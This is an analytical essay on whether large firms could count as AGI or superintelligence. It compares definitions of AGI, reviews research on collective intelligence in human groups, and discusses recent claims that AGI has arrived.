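Many of the questions that Hendrycks and colleagues use are easy for people, such as whether two words rhyme or what happens when somebody drops a glass bottle on concrete. An employee with a good all-round education would get most of the marks. A firm might do worse than that employee if it insisted on answering collectively. In one speed test, the subject must say "hello" immediately after reading the instruction, and a firm that had to consult two departments first would fail. The firm could let one employee take the whole exam, but this would mainly show that the employee is generally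 intelligent.

Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they don't mean "a superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know, and that their subject is human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". These qualifications mean that a machine can meet the standard without knowing everything that everybody knows. They don't rule out testing an aggregate of people, such as a firm. The definition excludes firms by specifying "AI", as the Levels scheme does.

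Another part of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument counts against the company even without that word. They test abilities separately because a system can use a strength in one to cover for a weakness in another, which they call a "capability contortion". A language model that can't form lasting memories may reread an enormous transcript instead, or it may search a database for facts that it can't recall reliably. They think such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. One could see everything the company does as a workaround of this kind, since whenever it needs an ability, it finds somebody who has it.

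This definition does not include autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which offers a framework for judging claims about AGI, points out that definitions of this kind exclude autonomous action and don't make clear whether answering when prompted is enough. The company's ability to run its own affairs helped its case a little under OpenAI's charter, but it doesn't count here.

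### Whose generality is it?

The company does well on these tests because it gives each task to an employee who is already generally intelligent. This suggests that its generality comes from its employees. Similarly, a man who can phone enough clever friends can answer questions on almost any subject without knowing much himself, and few people would call him a genius. Without employees, the company's charts, rules and files would not be enough to answer any of the test questions.

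Defenders of the company can reply that brains delegate too, and we still regard a person's intelligence as her own, not just as that of her brain regions. One part of the brain handles most of vision, and others handle speech. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do maths, play chess and compose music.

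Legg and Hutter give a similar answer to an argument by the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese following written rules so well that he can answer questions in Chinese. Searle thought this showed that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that they care only about what the whole system can do. By that reasoning, it shouldn't matter whether the company finds an answer in a rulebook or gets it from a lawyer.

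But neurons are not generally intelligent. No neuron can write a letter, and no single brain region could pass the exam that Hendrycks and colleagues set, so a brain's general intelligence must come from the way its parts work together. The company's employees could have passed most of the exam before they joined, so most of the abilities attributed to the company are ones its parts already had. In this respect the company differs from Searle's room, which has an ability that none of its parts has.

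How much this weakens the company's case depends on the standard. If the standard is one well-educated adult, the company adds almost nothing to what many of its employees could do alone. If the standard is to match skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, no employee meets it, because the lawyer can't do the pharmacist's job and the pharmacist can't write the software. That breadth arguably belongs to the company as a whole. The company also has to find the right employees for each task, check their answers and combine them.

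Even so, breadth is weak evidence, because a good telephone directory also gives access to experts in every field. Evidence that the company does better than the same people could do separately would be more convincing. Psychologists have tried to measure whether groups have a general ability of this sort.

The objection that a firm only borrows its generality from its employees would also apply to a data centre running a thousand copies of a program as capable as a person. Each copy is generally intelligent, so it would be odd to say that there is no general intelligence in the building. It seems better to say that borrowed ability is real but shouldn't be counted twice. A company with 100,000 employees isn't an additional general intelligence just because it can do what they can do. This matters to someone counting minds, but much less to a rival or a regulator, who has to deal with the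 ability whoever owns it.

The objection doesn't apply to a group of narrow AI programs that can do together what none of them can do alone. If such a group were general, its generality couldn't have come from any one member.

### If firms count, AGI is centuries old

If one sets this objection aside and counts the company as generally intelligent, older companies must count too. The East India Company, founded in 1600, employed navigators, accountants, soldiers and translators, and came to govern large parts of India. If it was an AGI, then AGI has existed for centuries, and AI laboratories could not use the term to judge whether they had built what they are now spending vast sums to develop.

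Some people might accept this and say that AGI has existed for a long time. They would then need another word for what investors, governments and worried researchers are waiting for, and the argument about definitions would start again with that word.

A company is artificial in the ordinary sense that people made it, so the word "artificial" in AGI doesn't by itself exclude companies. Hobbes called the state an artificial man, and the US Supreme Court called the corporation an artificial being. To exclude companies, "artificial" has to mean something like "not consisting of people". That meaning is reasonable, but anyone who uses it should be able to explain why a system's composition matters if the abilities are the same.

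Cost is one reason. To answer a legal question, the company has to pay a lawyer, whose wages don't fall much from year to year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If costs keep falling fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. The first AGI might well cost more than a team of people, but at that rate it would soon cost less.

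Legg and Hutter considered including resource limits in their definition but decided that this would be "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. Their argument is persuasive about intelligence, but people mostly care about AGI because of its potential effects on jobs, science and power, which depend heavily on how much it costs. Other definitions do include resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Under his definition, the company would show less intelligence whenever it held a meeting about something that one employee could have settled.

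Firms and programs also differ in speed. Engineers can make a program run faster by giving it better hardware, but hiring more people doesn't make any of them think faster. Genewein and colleagues point out that language models can already take in several books in seconds. A company can read a thousand books at once by giving one to each of a thousand employees, but then somebody has to combine what they learned.

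The most important difference between a program and a company may be that a program's owner can copy it, along with everything it has learned, and start or stop the copies as needed. A company has to find and train each new employee, and an experienced pharmacist it hires has usually left another job. Founding a company therefore mostly rearranges the general intelligence the world already has, while copying a program adds to it. This is probably the best reason not to call the East India Company an AGI.

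The company also depends on people, who can refuse an order or leak a document, as List observed. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI for which this dependence matters more than it does for AGI. "Replacement AI" does almost every task better and more cheaply than people do, making human labour obsolete. "Recursive AI" does all AI research and development without human input. A company of people can't be either of these. But "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence, and many well-run companies with good legal departments would fit this definition if it didn't require an AI. Such a company can do without its founders, and eventually without any particular employee, as long as it has some employees.

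People who define AGI by capability alone can usually leave out how easily a system can be copied or sped up, because they have computer programs in mind, and a program with the required ability would normally be easy to copy and speed up. A firm with that ability would not be, so it could meet the definition without having most of the effects that make people interested in AGI.

### Using firms as the yardstick

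Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, place large organisations on the scale without deciding whether they are minds. They use "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as one median person on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Level 2 in the Levels scheme, although Level 2 is stricter because it compares a system with people who have the relevant skill.

Their standard for superintelligence, or ASI, is far higher. An ASI must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually every task that people care about, even when such a group spends ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A group like this is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI must also be at least ten times faster, so it would have at most a year for each problem.

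The definition includes a date because people with better tools can do more, so the standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues chose such a large group because a single ASI might run as millions of copies at once, and it would be hard to say whether that was one system or many. Nobody needs to settle this if the system has to beat the largest useful group of people either way.

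On this scale the company easily meets the standard for AGI in ability, and only the word "artificial" excludes it. It can't meet the standard for ASI, because an ASI has to outperform roughly this kind of company. The company might outdo the experts of 2010 on problems where newer tools help, but not on nearly everything and at ten times the speed. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two standards, but they don't name it. A large, well-run firm would belong in that category.

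Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that deals with firms more directly. Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs about as well alone as it does with a large group of people. A firm fails this test because it can't do anything without people. They rejected the definition partly because it might be much harder to meet, since people can use AI to extend their own abilities.

The main weakness of this standard is that nobody can run the experiment it requires. What a real research field achieved in a decade is an imperfect substitute, because its members would have been competing for grants and working on many problems at once.

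### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, admitted at a briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

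Within days Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. He had an interest in the claim, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). It was his second such declaration that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents.

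Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed, so it is hard to say whether they were right. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, the claim can't be true or false because there is no pass mark. Under OpenAI's charter, it depends on how much paid work Astra can do by itself. OpenAI reported that the model scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Hendrycks and colleagues would require full marks on all ten abilities, and they warn that a system that scored 90 per cent but had no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia.

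Researchers who spoke to Musser disagreed for similar reasons. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level of intelligence. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general even though they could barely write a sentence, so he thinks AGI arrived years ago. By that standard, a small firm would be general even if its staff were not very intelligent. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before the big laboratories took it up, thinks it has not yet been achieved. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading. No firm could pass Bach's test, because a firm is made up of people and so cannot be more compact than one person.

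Some of the evidence about Astra depends on what one counts as part of the system, which was also the problem with the company. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. The same Astra model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A company would also do much worse if its staff had to throw away their notes after every meeting, and few people would test it that way.

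Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what several systems did. One could instead credit OpenAI as a whole, including its models, computers and researchers, but then the general intelligence would be a company.

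## Collective intelligence: whether groups have a measurable general ability

A firm can use its employees' general intelligence by passing each task to someone who is good at it. It would have a stronger claim to being a general intelligence itself if groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others, and their members' individual abilities didn't fully explain why. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reported that small groups do have a general ability of this kind, and psychologists have argued about it ever since.

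### The general factor in individuals

Woolley and colleagues took their method from intelligence testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman documented that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. The scores could have been unrelated if each test drew on separate skills. People who were good at one test could even have tended to be bad at another if practising for one meant neglecting the other.

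Psychologists measure such relationships with a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two scores are unrelated. They use factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities, or factors, that could account for all the correlations at once. The first factor is roughly the weighted average of the scores that correlates most strongly with the individual tests. Its share of the variance (the differences in people's scores) is the average of its squared correlations with the tests. In intelligence tests this share is usually 30 to 50 per cent, and later factors account for much less. Psychologists call the first factor general intelligence, or *g*. An intelligence test that takes an hour or less helps to predict school grades, success in many jobs and even life expectancy.

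These percentages are less impressive than they sound. If there are n tests, and every pair of them has the same positive correlation r, the first factor accounts for this share of the variance:

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Even if five tests are unrelated, a single factor can explain 20 per cent of the variation in their scores, because the factor could simply be one of the tests. If every pair of tests has a fairly weak correlation of 0.3, the share rises to 44 per cent.

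### The 2010 experiments

Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in two studies. In Study 1 they randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, who worked together for up to five hours. Each person took an intelligence test, and each group then did five tasks. The average correlation between a group's scores on different tasks was 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variance and the next for only 18 per cent. Woolley and colleagues called the first factor *c*, for collective intelligence. It was much more closely related to some tasks than to others:

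| Task | Correlation with *c* | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
| Moral reasoning | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

At the end of the session, each group played checkers against a computer. Performance in this game had a correlation of 0.52 with the group's *c* score, 0.18 with its members' average intelligence, and 0.13 with the intelligence of its most intelligent member. The last two correlations were not statistically significant. But 40 groups are too few to measure a correlation precisely, and the true figure for average intelligence could be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.5.

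Study 2 used 152 groups of two to five people and a wider range of tasks. The results were similar, with the first factor explaining 44 per cent of the variance and the next explaining 20 per cent. The final task was an architectural design problem. Among 63 people who did it alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. When groups did it, *c* predicted their results, and the average intelligence of their members added almost nothing to the prediction.

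Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict it. Groups did better if their members were good at telling what people are feeling from pictures of their eyes (0.26), and worse if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also did better (0.23), apparently in large part because the women scored higher on the eyes test.

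If these results are right, much of a group's general ability comes from how its members deal with one another. Anyone who argues that a company is generally intelligent needs this to be true, because it would mean that some of the ability belongs to the company itself and not to its individual members.

### The critics

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the evidence for *c* was weak. They found that the general factor accounted for little of the variance on many tasks, such as brainstorming (see table). They also suspected that some groups hadn't tried very hard. A group that rushes through every task will do badly on all of them, which creates correlations between scores on different tasks even if groups have no general ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence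 in Groups*, replied that the data didn't support this explanation.

Differences in effort shouldn't necessarily be dismissed anyway. Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* later listed effort, good strategy and good use of members' skills among the processes that make a group collectively intelligent. A company whose staff have given up will be bad at most things for years, and anyone predicting its performance would want to know that. Boredom during a psychology experiment probably predicts much less about a group's later performance.

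In new experiments, Barlow and Dennis found no general factor in groups that communicated by computer (*Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, LSE Business Review, 2017). The groups did a brainstorming task, a choice between alternatives, a negotiation, and a more complex task that combined all three. The original team had reported in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (Engel and colleagues, 2014) that the eyes test predicted collective intelligence as well online as face to face, so communicating by computer can't fully explain Barlow and Dennis's result.

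The strongest evidence against a separate group ability comes from Bates and Gupta's *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). In its three new studies with 312 people, members' IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group performance. Bates and Gupta also combined two of the studies in a structural equation model, a statistical method that separates what the tasks have in common from what is peculiar to each. In this model, members' IQ accounted for practically all of the differences in the general factor. The eyes test helped to predict performance on only one task, a word-completion exercise. These results suggest that groups do have a general ability, but that it consists only of their members' intelligence.

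*High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) supported neither side completely. The study tested 85 university students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. One factor covered vocabulary, and the other covered puzzles, brainstorming and memory. The groups' scores were not significantly related to the eyes test, equal turn-taking or the proportion of women. The groups also imagined being stranded on the moon and ranked 15 items by usefulness. Their earlier scores barely predicted their performance on this task (a correlation of 0.11). With so few groups, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

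The correlation between members' average IQ and their group's score on visual puzzles was 0.69 in Rowe and colleagues' experiment but 0.19 in Woolley and colleagues' Study 1. The lower figure may reflect chance or a poor measure of individual intelligence, since it would be strange if clever people were hardly any better at puzzles when they worked together.

### The reply from the original team

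In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, answered the critics with much more data, from 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, which accounted for 44 per cent of the variance on average and predicted performance on later tasks. How well members worked together was about twice as important as their individual skill in predicting this factor.

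Woolley argues that studies that found a larger role for individual ability used too many tasks that depend on individual skill. This is plausible, since an intelligent person can solve a visual puzzle without much help but can't negotiate alone. But it also weakens the claim that *c* is general, because if the balance between skill and teamwork depends on the tasks researchers choose, a group's ability depends partly on the task. A review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, which Rowe and colleagues summarise, found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. Much of company managers' work, such as planning and settling conflicts, falls outside that category.

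All 22 studies came from the original team, and about half were unpublished. Rowe and colleagues point out that the analysis left out other published tests of collective intelligence, most of which had reached different conclusions. The researchers also measured teamwork while the groups were doing the tasks. A group that works hard on the tasks will tend to score well, so the measure of teamwork may partly be another measure of the result.

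The two sides disagree less about the data than about how to interpret them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28 in Woolley and colleagues' Study 1, 0.27 in Riedl and colleagues' analysis and 0.26 in Rowe and colleagues' experiment. So groups that are good at one task seem to be slightly better at others. One general factor could explain this, but so could two related factors, or some groups having cleverer members.

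Some of the original team have since adopted a more complicated model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed data from the same number of studies, people and groups, and concluded that collective intelligence arises from three narrower factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. The model worked especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to learn who knew what. This may be relevant to firms, most of which are much older than any laboratory group.

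### A general factor is not a level of ability

Even if *c* exists, groups may not be generally intelligent, because factor analysis only describes how scores differ. If every company were equally brilliant at everything, their scores wouldn't differ and there would be no general factor. A collection of unintelligent groups could have a very strong one if the same group did best on every task.

A general factor also appears in the test scores of AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten standard tests, and one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. This means that a model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the rest. The figure is well above the usual one for people, but that doesn't make the models more generally intelligent than people. In *CogBattery*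 (2026), which used psychological tasks instead, the first component accounted for only 39 per cent of the variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it.

Definitions of AGI that set a standard, such as Hendrycks and colleagues', require a certain level of performance, so a company couldn't meet them just by having a higher *c* score than other firms. A separate line of research, on what *Collective intelligence in teams* calls synergy, comes closer to the question. Its researchers ask whether a group achieves more than its members could separately.

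Recent work on synergy often looks at groups that include both people and AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one case the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent, but together they were right only 69 per cent of the time, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. The combined groups lost mainly on tasks that involved making decisions and gained on tasks that involved creating content.

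Experiments with larger groups have had mixed results too. In a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, summarised in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), teams that used AI performed best. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), groups of three that included AI members did not generally do better than groups of people, although an AI that disagreed with its teammates helped on an analytical task. Li, Marjieh and colleagues found in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) that mixed groups guessed words better than groups of only people or only AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review from October, still describes the evidence as dependent on the task and on what the group is compared with. These experiments mostly measure one kind of task at a time, so they can't show whether a mixed group has a general ability.

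### From five people to 100,000

Most of these results are hard to apply to a large firm. Everyone in a group of three can talk to everyone else, but a company of 100,000 employees contains about five billion pairs of people, and most of those pairs will never talk. Equal turn-taking could still help within each team, but teams also have to find out what other teams are doing, and skill at reading people's eyes doesn't help much with that. Pilgrim, Mann and Biro (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, point out that larger groups have more memory, more information from their surroundings and more capacity to process it, but also face coordination problems.

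Individual intelligence would also play a different role in large groups. IQ tests are scaled so that the standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average, is 15 points. The average IQs of random groups of three have a standard deviation of nearly 9 points, so some groups are much cleverer than others by luck. For random groups of 100,000, the figure is about 0.05 points. If firms that size hired at random, their workforces would have practically the same average IQ, and any difference in ability would have to come from how they were organised. In reality, some firms hire much more selectively than others, so a firm that does well at everything may do so because it pays more and attracts cleverer people.

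Firms also specialise, which laboratory groups don't have time to do. If somebody tested shipbuilders and law firms on building ships and defending people in court, scores on the two tasks would have a strong negative correlation, since each kind of firm would do well only at its own trade. This wouldn't show that either lacked general ability, because each might learn the other's trade fairly quickly if it had to.

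### How to test a firm

A fair test would therefore use tasks that are new to all the firms taking part. Woolley's approach to testing small groups is a reasonable place to start. It combines four types of task (generating ideas, choosing an answer, negotiating, and carrying out a plan) with different degrees of dependence between members. In some tasks members work separately and add up their results, in others each member passes work to the next, and in others everyone's work depends on everyone else's.

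A larger version of the test, for firms, might include proposing ways for a city to use less water, forecasting next year's harvest in a country where the firm has no business, getting its divisions to agree on how to share a painful budget cut, and moving a hospital to a new building over a weekend. The tasks must be too large for one employee, or the firm could hand them to its cleverest one. All the firms should have the same budget and deadline, and the rules would have to specify whether they could hire consultants. Otherwise the test might mostly measure how much outside help each could afford.

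Such a test would also need many firms, and few large companies would volunteer. Rowe and colleagues calculated that 26 groups were enough to detect a correlation as strong as the 0.52 in the original checkers result. But their earlier review put the average correlation between *c* and later tasks at 0.26, and detecting a correlation of that size as reliably would take more than a hundred groups.

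Testing a single firm is more practical, and *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of MoltBook, a social network for over two million AI agents. The researchers posted problems there while posing as ordinary users. Some problems required difficult reasoning, some required agents to combine information from several posts, and some required only a relevant reply. The network did worse than single leading AI models, mainly because most posts got no replies. An investigator could run a similar test in a company by giving each of three departments one piece of a problem's solution and seeing whether anybody put the pieces together.

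Li, Li and colleagues count a group as collectively intelligent if it beats its best member working alone. A firm of 100,000 would pass this test too easily on a broad set of tasks, since no employee can be a good lawyer, pharmacist and engineer at once. A better comparison is with the same employees working separately, with their answers combined by a simple rule, such as taking a vote or asking whoever has the best qualifications. Anything the firm achieved beyond that would come from its organisation.

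One could also repeat the test with new problems after ten or twenty years, when most of the staff had left. If the firm did about as well with employees no more able than their predecessors, that would be good evidence that the ability belonged to the firm. If its former employees had taken the ability with them to their new jobs, the ability probably belonged to them.

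## Superintelligence: which tasks a firm does better than any person, and what limits it

A large company can cover a wide range of tasks by hiring specialists. To be superintelligent, it would also have to do most of those tasks far better than the best specialist working alone. It clearly does on some tasks. For example, no single engineer could design a modern airliner, but Boeing has designed many. On other tasks, a company does only about as well as the best person it can find, and sometimes worse.

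### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, distinguished three ways in which a system might far exceed a human mind.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a working copy of a human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

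A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to part of the book *Superintelligence*, explains that adding members or organising them better can improve such a system.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

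Firms come closest to the collective form of superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety. But Bostrom's standard for that form requires a system's overall performance to vastly exceed that of "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. Existing companies, governments and scientific communities are all current cognitive systems, so a company can't qualify unless it vastly outperforms every other organisation. Bostrom accepted that this standard changes over time. He thought present-day humanity might be approaching collective superintelligence compared with the human groups of the last ice age.

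His earlier definition, from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and repeated in 2003, compared a system with the best human brains instead. Companies fail that test because one person can outdo them in many fields, and they fail the later one because they are among the things a system must outperform.

A standard for superintelligence that changes over time is a problem for anyone who expects dramatic effects when AI becomes superintelligent. If a certain level of ability causes those effects, an organisation with the same ability should cause them too, whatever the year. Genewein and colleagues' standard avoids this problem by using a fixed date. But under any of these standards, a single verdict on a whole company obscures how much its advantage over one person varies from task to task.

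### Work that divides and work that doesn't

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, writes that firms are far better than any individual at work that many people can do at the same time. Boeing can have separate teams work on the wings, landing gear and cockpit once they have agreed how the parts will fit together. On work that doesn't divide in this way, he thinks a firm's performance ranges from worse than a typical person's to about as good as a very able person's.

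Most jobs are a mixture. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much extra processors can speed up a calculation, and it applies to people too. Suppose a share p of a job divides equally among n people, and the rest has to happen one step after another. Together they finish this many times faster than one person would:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90 per cent of a job can be divided among people, ten people finish it about five times faster than one person, and a thousand finish it about ten times faster. Adding more people after that hardly helps, because the other tenth of the work can't be divided. These estimates are optimistic, since they leave out the time people spend in meetings.

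Yudkowsky uses the board game Go as an example of work that is hard to divide among people. He imagined a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, when the best players could still beat any computer. The company could pick the strongest player on its staff, but advice from thousands of weaker colleagues wouldn't improve that person's game much, and the world champion would still win.

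He also cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who voted on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but the game was close, and he said he had never put as much effort into any other. Much of the team's strength came from good organisation. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the team's official advisers, kept a shared record of the moves people had analysed and the objections to each, so that they didn't repeat one another's work. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Kasparov sometimes consulted two colleagues and some voters used chess software, so the game wasn't purely a contest between one mind and many.

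Later crowds have had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat around 70,000 people in 2024, as Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In May 2025, more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw in 32 moves, although people had predicted he would win easily, according to Rediff's *Carlsen held to a draw by more than 1.4 lakh players* (2025). Carlsen told TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess*, that his opponents had played very soundly but perhaps hadn't chosen the most enterprising moves. This roughly fits how voting works, since it is better at removing blunders than at finding brilliant moves. The draw suggests that a crowd can sometimes match the best player in the world, but not that it can do much better. It may not be evidence even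 of a match, since anyone voting could have consulted a chess program stronger than Carlsen.

Scientific discovery can be even harder to divide. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably fail to invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, even with plenty of time between them. Bostrom describes some problems in which everything depends on everything else and nobody can check one step separately from the rest. Nobody could have split the idea that matter curves space and time between teams in the way that Boeing can give an aircraft's wings to one team.

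Even so, Einstein shared a little of the work on general relativity with his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician who helped him with the geometry. A real institution can also do better than ten thousand average physicists by hiring an exceptional one. The Prussian Academy of Sciences employed Einstein when he completed the theory in 1915, though few people would say that the academy discovered it.

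Experiments with small groups fit this pattern fairly well. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* summarises seven studies, most of which found that groups did better than individuals. In a 1938 study, groups were better at completing limericks and solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. One possible reason is that people can divide up the clues and then check whether their answers fit, while somebody composing a crossword has to make all the words fit together. In a 1952 experiment with the game of twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

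### Picking the best idea

Even when work doesn't divide, a group can ask all its members for an idea and use the best one. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, used a simple simulation to see how much this could help. He assumed that the quality of people's ideas follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most ideas are close to average and very good ones are rare. One can measure how good an idea is in standard deviations above the average. On this assumption, the best idea from a group has the following expected quality:

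| People asked | Best idea, in standard deviations above average | How often one person would have an idea at least that good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | once in 16 tries |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | once in 1,700 tries |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | once in 1.7 million tries |

A thousand people do very well by this measure, because they choose an idea that an individual would rarely have. But the gains shrink quickly. Asking 1,000 people instead of 10 adds 1.7 standard deviations, and asking a million instead of 1,000 adds only 1.6 more. Asking all eight billion people on Earth would bring the total to about 6.4 standard deviations.

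Miles points out that real companies would do worse than this. The calculation treats everyone's ideas as independent, but colleagues often have the same training and read the same reports. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is 0.5, the best of 1,000 ideas is only 2.3 standard deviations above average, because everyone tends to do badly on the same problems.

The calculation also assumes that the group can tell which idea is best. Suppose managers rate all the ideas, and their ratings have a 0.5 correlation with the ideas' real quality. The idea they choose from 1,000 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, hardly better than a perfect judge would get from ten people. Raising the correlation to 0.75 would help about as much as asking a million people instead of a thousand. A company with plenty of ideas may therefore gain more from better judgement by its managers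 than from more suggestions.

Judging an idea is usually easier than coming up with it, but not always. Anyone can see that a rocket design was bad after the rocket explodes, but finding the fault in the blueprints takes much the same skills as designing a good rocket.

Miles's best example comes from 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it helped win the game. Miles argues that a company of human Go players would never have made that move, and that even if one had suggested it, the others would have rejected it.

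A firm could in principle get round this limit. A comment on AISafety.info's article suggests that people could organise themselves to imitate a greater mind, a bit like Block's imaginary nation of people who each do the job of one nerve cell. For instance, a company's staff could work through AlphaGo's calculations by hand and arrive at the same strange move without any of them needing to understand why it was good.

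Clerks carrying out a Go program by hand would be far too slow. If judging one position took a billion multiplications, a company with 100,000 clerks, each doing one multiplication every ten seconds, would need more than a day. A program like AlphaGo examines many thousands of positions before each move. The hard part, though, would be writing the program in the first place.

### Slow reactions and poor judgement

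A company that hires more people gains capacity but not speed. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to complete one piece of work. Posting a box of disks can move more data per day than a slow internet connection, but the first file takes days to arrive. Similarly, a company can answer a million letters in a week, but it may take longer to answer a difficult one than one person working alone would, because several departments have to read it.

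A company can still react quickly if it has done its thinking beforehand. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can try to stop the thief immediately because the company has already decided on its procedures and made sure that somebody would be there, which may have taken months. When the procedures don't cover a situation, the company either relies on the judgement of whoever is there or takes a long time to decide.

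Yudkowsky also thinks companies are poor at combining what their employees know. He calls a system epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't find predictable errors in its estimates, and instrumentally efficient if you can't find a better way for it to achieve its goals. A good chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, so if it makes a move that looks silly, the player should conclude the move is better than it looks.

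Nobody treats companies that way. They seldom use internal prediction markets, where employees can bet on, for example, whether a product will be ready on time. Yudkowsky suspects this is because the results would often embarrass overconfident managers. A comment under the AI Impacts article adds that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or abandons a bad plan, which suggests that many outsiders had already noticed the mistake. Someone replied that efficiency is relative. Investors may see a company's mistakes because they pool the knowledge of far more people than the company does, but the company may still make fewer mistakes than most individuals would.

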